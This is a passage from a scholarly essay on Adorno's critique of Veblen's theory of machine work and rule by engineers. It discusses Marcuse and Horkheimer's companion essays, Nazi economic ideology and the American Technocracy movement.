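Adorno replied that Marx had no psychology at all, "and for good theoretical reasons". In Marx's theory, the law of value (roughly, that goods exchange according to the labour needed to make them) governs owners and workers alike, whatever they feel. Workers therefore have objective interests that follow from their position, even if they do not recognise them. Adorno allowed that Veblen might have understood the workers' state of mind better than Marx. But the sceptical, unpatriotic, irreligious worker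 in whom Veblen saw hope reminded Adorno of the cynicism of "very large sections" of the German population under Hitler (p. 410). Adorno wanted to destroy the habits that machine work produces because he thought they contained false judgements about society as a whole.

The German comparison is a useful warning that people can lose faith in old authorities without becoming free. But Adorno cites no evidence about what German workers thought or whether machines had made them think it.

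It is also unclear how Adorno could know an interest that its holders do not recognise. A person with an undetected illness has such an interest in being treated, and a doctor can check this by explaining the diagnosis and seeing whether the patient wants treatment. Adorno offers no comparable test. He says the system itself keeps workers from seeing their interest, so a worker who disagrees with him only seems to confirm the theory. He also criticises the physician for treating people as cases, while claiming to know better than workers what is good for them.

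Adorno's argument about scarcity offers a better basis for claims about people's interests, although he does not use it this way. If industry could feed and house everyone but fails to, people without food or housing have an interest in changing that, and few of them would deny it. This establishes an interest in having enough, but an interest in a classless society needs further argument. Veblen also thought that people could fail to pursue what would benefit them, but his explanation, that they are hungry and exhausted, is easier to check. One could give such people food and rest and see whether they begin to want change.

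### Two companion essays

Herbert Marcuse, another philosopher at the Institute, published *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* in the same volume of the journal as Adorno's essay. Marcuse (1941) credits Veblen as one of the first to trace the modern matter-of-fact attitude to machine work, but uses his account to explain obedience. People who operate machines learn that they get results only by following the directions. Marcuse thought this lesson spread to offices, schools and leisure. His example is a man on a long drive who follows the map and the road signs, stops at the car park with the best view, and rests when an advertisement suggests it. The directions all serve his comfort, and he would seem a crank if he refused them. For Marcuse, such a person distrusts every value that goes beyond observed facts, and so has no standard for rejecting the arrangements around him.

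Veblen had expected the same matter-of-factness to break up old institutions. But he also remarked that machine tenders learn to accept results uncritically, which is much closer to Marcuse's view. Since most factory workers were more like tenders than engineers, this remark weakens his expectation.

Yet Marcuse did not blame the machines. "Technics by itself can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty", he wrote, and he gave Nazi Germany as an example of an efficient economy that served oppression. The same machines could shorten the time people spend producing necessities and leave them free to develop in their own ways. He expected that people would still grieve for those they loved, but without also fearing poverty. Marcuse thus describes in more detail the abundance that Adorno only mentions. He has more trouble explaining how people trained to comply would bring it about. He looked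 partly to a democratically controlled public administration, but that requires citizens who can still think for themselves.

*The End of Reason*, by Horkheimer, applies the criticism of adaptation to reason itself. Philosophers once expected reason to justify ideals such as freedom and justice, but in Horkheimer's account it has shrunk to "the optimum adaptation of means to ends" (p. 368). When dictators appeal to reason, he writes, they mean that they have the most tanks and that others should be rational enough to give in. He traces this to an old link between reason and self-preservation. People learned to restrain their desires because they depended on society for their lives and property. Under fascism, staying alive requires such complete adjustment that "self-preservation has lost its 'self'" (p. 376). Horkheimer describes people who came out of the concentration camps using their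 jailers' jargon and insisting that they had not been treated so badly.

Those former prisoners had adapted, if survival is the only test. The example is less damaging to Veblen, who judged adaptation by how well a whole community lives. Horkheimer also moves quickly from the camps to industrial society in general, with little evidence that the two work alike. But he thought reason could still recognise injustice by "calling things by their name" (p. 387), almost the same words that Adorno uses for the task of philosophy, though he denied that reason could stand outside history and perceive the true order of things. He also thought that people now saw everything through ready-made concepts, which he called "the false consciousness of today". Even so, he wrote on the last page, they could realise for a brief moment that they no longer needed the interests of self-preservation that set them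 against one another.

### A reply on Veblen's behalf

Rick Tilman defends Veblen's claims about machine work in *The Frankfurt School and the problem of social rationality in Thorstein Veblen* (Tilman 1999), having earlier written on the same dispute in *Critical Theory and Institutional Economics* (Simich and Tilman 1980). He argues that the criticisms arose partly because Veblen never set out his ideas in a systematic treatise and used terms that Adorno, Marcuse and Horkheimer did not know. He restates Veblen's thesis about "transfer effects" on workers, which seems to mean that habits learned at the machine carry over into the rest of life. He also faults the three critics for not adequately examining Veblen's claims in their American political setting.

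Both complaints have some support in Adorno's essay. Adorno sometimes moves from Veblen's idea that institutions should fit technology to the different idea that individuals should submit to whatever exists. He also judges Veblen's hopes for factory workers by what had happened in Germany, without discussing how American workers thought or voted. But a clearer account of Veblen's terms would not settle whether workers should have to adapt to machines other people chose, and that question arose in American factories as much as in German ones.

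## Whether rule by engineers would end domination

Under Veblen's plan, engineers would take over the owners' power to choose the machines and set their pace. Adorno thought this would continue domination in a new form. He argues this in little more than a page (pp. 397–398) and adds related criticisms of Veblen's economics on the next three pages. Veblen's text supports some of the argument's claims much better than others.

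### What technology is for

Adorno starts from a passage where Veblen writes that mechanical technology is impersonal and that "its end is very simply to serve human needs". He replies that technology has no end of its own apart from the society that uses it. He adds that if technology did have its own end, that end would be production itself, which meets needs only indirectly.

Adorno made two small errors in copying the passage ("requisitive" for "requisite" and "powers" for "power"), but they don't affect its meaning. More importantly, he left out the beginning of the sentence. In Veblen's chapter *On the Circumstances Which Make for a Change*, the words about human needs end a sentence about raw materials, which industry draws from all over the world "in spite of obstructive national frontiers and patriotic animosities". Veblen was explaining why modern industry operates across borders.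 Most of the chapter describes how businessmen run industry for profit at the expense of human needs, so he hardly thought that technology served those needs in every kind of society.

But Veblen did treat the misuse of technology as interference from outside. He wrote that ignorant businessmen "manhandled" industry, as if industry would serve everyone once they stopped interfering. His own remarks count against this. He complained that engineers had freely lent their skills to the owners' obstructive tactics. In *A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians*, he also wrote that if supporters of the old order took up arms, the new council's duties would still be mainly technical, because war had become "substantially a matter of technology". If the same knowledge can serve an army or a cartel, Adorno is right that it has no built-in purpose. Marcuse made the same point about technics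 under the Nazis.

### Who decides what people need

Adorno next claimed that planning of Veblen's kind tends "to treat human needs as a function of the process of production". He meant that planners would start from what industry can produce and fit people to it, as he thought capitalism already did.

Veblen expected technicians to know "the community's habitual need and use of consumable goods". They would learn what people need largely from what people usually consume. But he also thought that about half of current output consisted of superfluous goods, so the technicians could not simply copy present habits. They would have to decide which goods to stop making, and Veblen gave consumers no seat on the council that would make this decision.

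Maximizing output also requires judgments that are not purely technical. An engineer can calculate how to make the most boots from a given amount of leather, but not how many boots are worth a ton of bread, or whether people would rather have less of both and a shorter working day. Veblen had good reasons to distrust prices as a guide. But he proposed to judge industry by "tangible performances" without saying how to compare them, and whoever compares them decides, in effect, what other people need.

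Veblen's text gives mixed evidence on whether the working day would be shorter. He said that abolishing salesmanship would halve the burden of work, which people could take as free time. Yet he tasked the council with keeping equipment and workers fully employed, and never mentioned leisure among its aims. Adorno traced this to a belief that labour is sacred, and saw in it "the asceticism of the Lutheran peasant" (p. 398). In a footnote on page 399, he quoted Veblen's suggestion that labour might acquire a "character of nobility" under socialism, and remarked that Veblen would elsewhere have exposed nobility as a product of predatory rank. But Veblen's sentence adds that labour already has this nobility for the well-to-do "in their complacent moods", so he seems to be mocking them at least as much as praising work.

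Parisi (2020), who defends Veblen, supplies better evidence for Adorno's claim. *Why is there Socialism in the United States?* quotes a 1918 memorandum in which Veblen discussed the Industrial Workers of the World, the union whose definition of sabotage he later borrowed. Veblen reduced the union's demands to "reasonable hours and good wages" and proposed employing its members as a permanent workforce that "can be shifted readily to any point where they are needed". Parisi thinks Veblen entirely missed the political meaning of the union's experiments in self-organisation. Veblen was writing in wartime, and good wages matter, but he treats the workers here as a resource to allocate, which is the tendency Adorno had in mind.

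### An elite that chooses itself

Adorno also charged that Veblen treated engineers as "a kind of elite" and did not see that such an elite would renew the social ranks he wanted to abolish. Adorno traced the idea to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French thinker who wanted scientists and industrialists to direct society. He argued that engineers and economists already ranked fairly high, and that although the irrational economy frustrated their work, this "in no way qualifies them to select themselves as dictators". He thought people who serve technology are prepared to command others in its name.

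Adorno's evidence is a sentence in which Veblen calls for "a suitable group of economists and engineers", drawn together "by self-selection". Adorno misapplies it, because the group's task in the memorandum is a preliminary inquiry into the waste caused by business management and the savings from ending it. Somebody has to begin such a study, and volunteering for it does not make the group's members dictators.

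Adorno could have made his case from a later sentence in the same chapter, where Veblen writes that industry is technically ripe for a "self-selected, but inclusive, Soviet of technicians", which would run the whole economy and "allow and disallow what they may agree on". The inquiry also leads towards this council, because the same group would draw up the organisation tables for the new order. By "inclusive" Veblen seems to mean that enough technicians would join, not that anyone else would. He describes no election, no term of office and no way to remove a director. He does mention "accredited spokesmen" from the branches of industry, who might be "deputies, commissioners, executives, or whatever they may be called". He did not seem to mind which they were, though deputies are often elected and executives usually are not.

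The only check Veblen names is that the technicians must "continue to have the support of the industrial rank and file". He thought this came close to requiring them to look after everyone's material welfare. The check has some force, since railway workers could stop a planned economy within days. It is much weaker against smaller wrongs. Workers who objected to one rule or one director would have to threaten everybody's food supply, and people without jobs in the key industries could not make such a threat.

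Veblen's description of America gives another reason to doubt that rule by engineers would end domination. He wrote that people looked up to the great owners with "awestruck deference", although the owners lived at their expense, and called absentee ownership "the idol of every true American heart". If people can support owners against their own interests for generations, their support for engineers would not prove that the engineers served them well.

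Adorno was less fair when he said that Veblen failed to distinguish the engineers' technical function from their social character. Veblen was scathing about their character. In *On the Circumstances Which Make for a Change*, he called them "a harmless and docile sort", well fed and "pretty well commercialized", with the younger ones deferring to the older. He thought this was a major reason no revolution was coming. But he did not explain how such people would become fit to govern industry. He barred businessmen from responsible posts because business had fixed their way of thinking, but set no similar test for commercialised engineers.

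Veblen's theory that daily work forms the mind also implies that the directors might acquire the habits of rulers. They would spend their days allocating materials and other people's labour, and Veblen himself described them as "something in the way of industrial statesmen". In 1899 he had listed government among the occupations of the leisure class.

Parisi rejects the charge of elitism, which the sociologist Daniel Bell also made. Parisi sees the engineers as the vanguard of all producers. He argues that their authority comes from practical knowledge built up by the whole community, and that the rules of efficiency grow out of cooperative work instead of coming from experts above it. Veblen did regard technical training as an extension of a "joint stock" of knowledge handed down by the community. This is a good reason to deny that engineers own what they know. But it gives nobody else a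 say in how they use that knowledge, and the engineers would still be an elite if nobody could dismiss them.

Adorno goes too far, though, when he calls the distinction between such an elite and everyone else "irrational". Railway passengers, for example, do not need to vote on how the signals work. Experts begin to dominate when they also decide what the work is for and others cannot replace them. An elected body that could dismiss the directors would answer much of Adorno's objection, and Veblen's scheme could include one. Adorno does not consider this or suggest any other way to run a complex industry.

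### Waste and exploitation

Adorno wrote, "What Veblen dislikes about capitalism is its waste rather than its exploitation" (p. 401). He thought Veblen objected less to appropriation, the taking of what others produce, than to the way the economy distributes goods. Yet Adorno also complained that fair distribution was only incidental to the engineers' scheme, when it should have been "determining its every step" (p. 398).

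"Incidental" is too strong a word for Veblen's interest in fair shares, though he gave them little thought. In the memorandum, he names an "equitable and sufficient supply" of goods as one of the council's main duties, and he returns to it when he discusses retail trade. But he never says whether "equitable" means equal shares, shares according to need or pay according to work, which would give very different incomes to an unmarried engineer and a labourer with five children. He also complained that economists had studied the distribution of income and property when they should have studied production.

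Adorno's passage on the engineers leaves out the main provision of Veblen's plan, the abolition of absentee ownership, which would end dividends and leave employers hardly any room to profit from other people's work. Adorno mentions absentee ownership only in a footnote on page 406, where he calls Veblen's hostility to credit "a protest against the self-alienation of men". He meant roughly that people face their own economy as an alien power they cannot control. The footnote may explain why Veblen disliked absentee ownership, but it does not mention his proposal to abolish it.

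Veblen also wrote that owners hold the industrial community "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to enjoy the yield of someone else's property. As Parisi explains, Veblen believed that all modern production draws on the community's shared knowledge, so nobody can claim a product as the result of individual work. Owners therefore collect an income from an inheritance that belongs to everyone. This is a theory of exploitation, though it differs from Marx's, which located exploitation in the unpaid part of the worker's labour.

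Adorno is closer to the truth about Veblen's emphasis. If the owners ran every plant at full capacity and still took half the proceeds, Marx's objection would still apply. Veblen would still have despised people who "get something for nothing", but most of his case in *The Engineers and the Price System* would no longer hold, because it rests on the output that owners hold back.

The plan would also leave much of working life as it was. Veblen promised that ending absentee ownership need not "materially disturb" the relations of people engaged in production, whether as workers or as consumers. This suggests that workers would take the same orders from the same foreman. The orders would serve the community's needs instead of a shareholder's income, which is an important difference, but Veblen gives workers no new right to question them. His promise supports Adorno's case better than either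 passage Adorno quotes, because it suggests that domination at work could continue after the owners' exploitation ended.

### Grasping and creating

On page 399, Adorno compares Veblen's division between pecuniary and industrial occupations to the German contrast between *raffend* (grasping) and *schaffend* (creating), which he does not translate or explain. The Nazis praised the German factory owner's capital as *schaffend* and condemned the capital of banks and moneylenders as *raffend* and Jewish.

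Gottfried Feder, the Nazi Party's economic theoretician according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Gottfried Feder*, gave the 1919 lecture that drew Hitler into the party. According to Spartacus Educational's *Gottfried Feder*, he wanted to keep capitalism and its factories, mines and machines but abolish interest, because it "created no value". Szejnmann (2015), in *Semantik der Kapitalismuskritik in Deutschland nach dem Ersten Weltkrieg*, shows that the Nazis attacked the rule of money while defending private property, and based their anti-capitalism on racial doctrine.

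The contrast was useful to employers. *National Socialism before Nazism* (Kedar, 2010) describes an earlier form among German nationalists before 1914, who called on all the "productive" strata of the nation to cooperate and so ignored class exploitation in industry. Workers who accepted this could blame bankers for their low wages and see their employer as an ally.

Adorno objected that Veblen split one economic process into a productive and an unproductive part, and implied that society could drop the second and keep the first. In Marx's theory, which Adorno followed here, the profits of banks and merchants come from labour in production, so exploitation begins in the factory. Adorno also thought that people who pride themselves on exposing swindles always turn their hatred on middlemen (p. 407). He did not call Veblen an antisemite. He noted that this distinction between productive and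 unproductive parts had a long history in America and Europe, and that two authors Veblen knew had used it, the American sociologist Lester Frank Ward and the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk.

The comparison fails for factory owners. Feder would have let them keep their factories, but under Veblen's definition nearly all of them are absentee owners, who would lose theirs. Veblen also divided activities rather than peoples, so his distinction cannot protect industrialists as Feder's did.

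But Adorno's wider objection still holds. Veblen treated absentee ownership as a legal fiction that industry could do without, yet somebody has to decide which industries should grow and which should shrink. Investors do this now, however badly, and Veblen would give the task to the council. He saw that the task was necessary, but he described it as allocating energy, equipment and materials, and hardly considered that it also gives whoever does it power over everyone else's work.

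Feder had trained as an engineer and founded a construction company. Szejnmann also lists engineers among the minority who favoured nationalist, state-directed economics after the First World War. These examples are evidence against Veblen's hope that technical work would free people from patriotism and other inherited beliefs, though they do not show that engineers in general leaned towards fascism.

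### Whether Veblen was planning a revolution

Scholars disagree about what Veblen was trying to do in these essays. Knoedler and Mayhew (1999), in *Thorstein Veblen and the Engineers*, describe a common view that he seriously predicted a revolution led by engineers and hoped to organise it. People who hold this view often point to his contact with a few progressive engineers at the New School for Social Research in New York, just after the war. Knoedler and Mayhew argue that he had described technicians in much the same way in 1900 and 1904. Many engineers had made similar arguments since the 1880s, and Veblen must have known that their movement was fading. On this account, he was a detached observer restating an old analysis for a wider audience.

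Stabile sees more of a change. In *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (1987), he argues that Veblen looked for a group whose values suited mass production and who could therefore bring about change. Veblen found it first among industrial workers and later among engineers, reacting each time to the group's activism. In *Veblen and the Political Economy of the Engineer* (1986), Stabile asks why such a radical thinker sided with such a conservative profession. He answers that engineers employed by corporations had already concluded that business methods were inefficient and had developed scientific management as a remedy.

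These accounts are partly compatible, because Veblen could have kept his view of machine work while changing his mind about who would act on it. His text supports Knoedler and Mayhew on revolution, since he says his argument has "none but a speculative interest". But he also specifies whom to keep out of office and how to prepare the public, which goes beyond detached observation. Parisi takes a middle position, reading the soviet as a theory of how an advanced industrial country could change without anyone seizing the state, because a seizure would have disrupted the production everyone depended on.

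If Veblen was only analysing the possibility of rule by engineers, Adorno was wrong to suggest that Veblen wanted to put them in power. Adorno's other criticisms would still apply, because Veblen could still be mistaken about whether engineers' control would end domination.

### The Technocracy movement

By the time Adorno called Veblen a technocrat, the word was associated with an American mass movement. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) traces the movement to the Technical Alliance, a small group of engineers and other professionals based at the New School, and names Veblen as a founding member. The Alliance produced reports on waste, much like the inquiry Veblen had proposed, and had broken up by 1921. Howard Scott, a member with few scientific credentials, helped revive it during the Depression as the Committee on Technocracy, which became a national craze in late 1932. After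 the committee split in January 1933, Scott founded Technocracy Incorporated.

The movement took from Veblen the beliefs that business wastes what industry could produce and that technicians should run industry as one system. It also had aims that are not in his memorandum: to replace money with energy vouchers, give every citizen an income based on production quotas, abolish political parties and keep watch on citizens' habits. Supporters wore grey and gave Roman salutes, and a 1937 essay in one of the movement's magazines contained the claim that "upon biologic fact, theories of democracy go to pieces". Veblen, by contrast, thought the engineers would need the active support of trained workers.

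The movement's uniforms and contempt for democracy fit Adorno's warning that a technical elite would bring back rank. But the movement never governed, and few of its members were engineers, so it is poor evidence of what engineers would do with power.

The Brooklyn Rail also finds technocratic ideas among today's technology investors, such as Peter Thiel, though it notes that these investors want to save capitalism rather than replace it. Veblen would have classed them as absentee owners, and his engineers were supposed to end absentee owners' control over industry.
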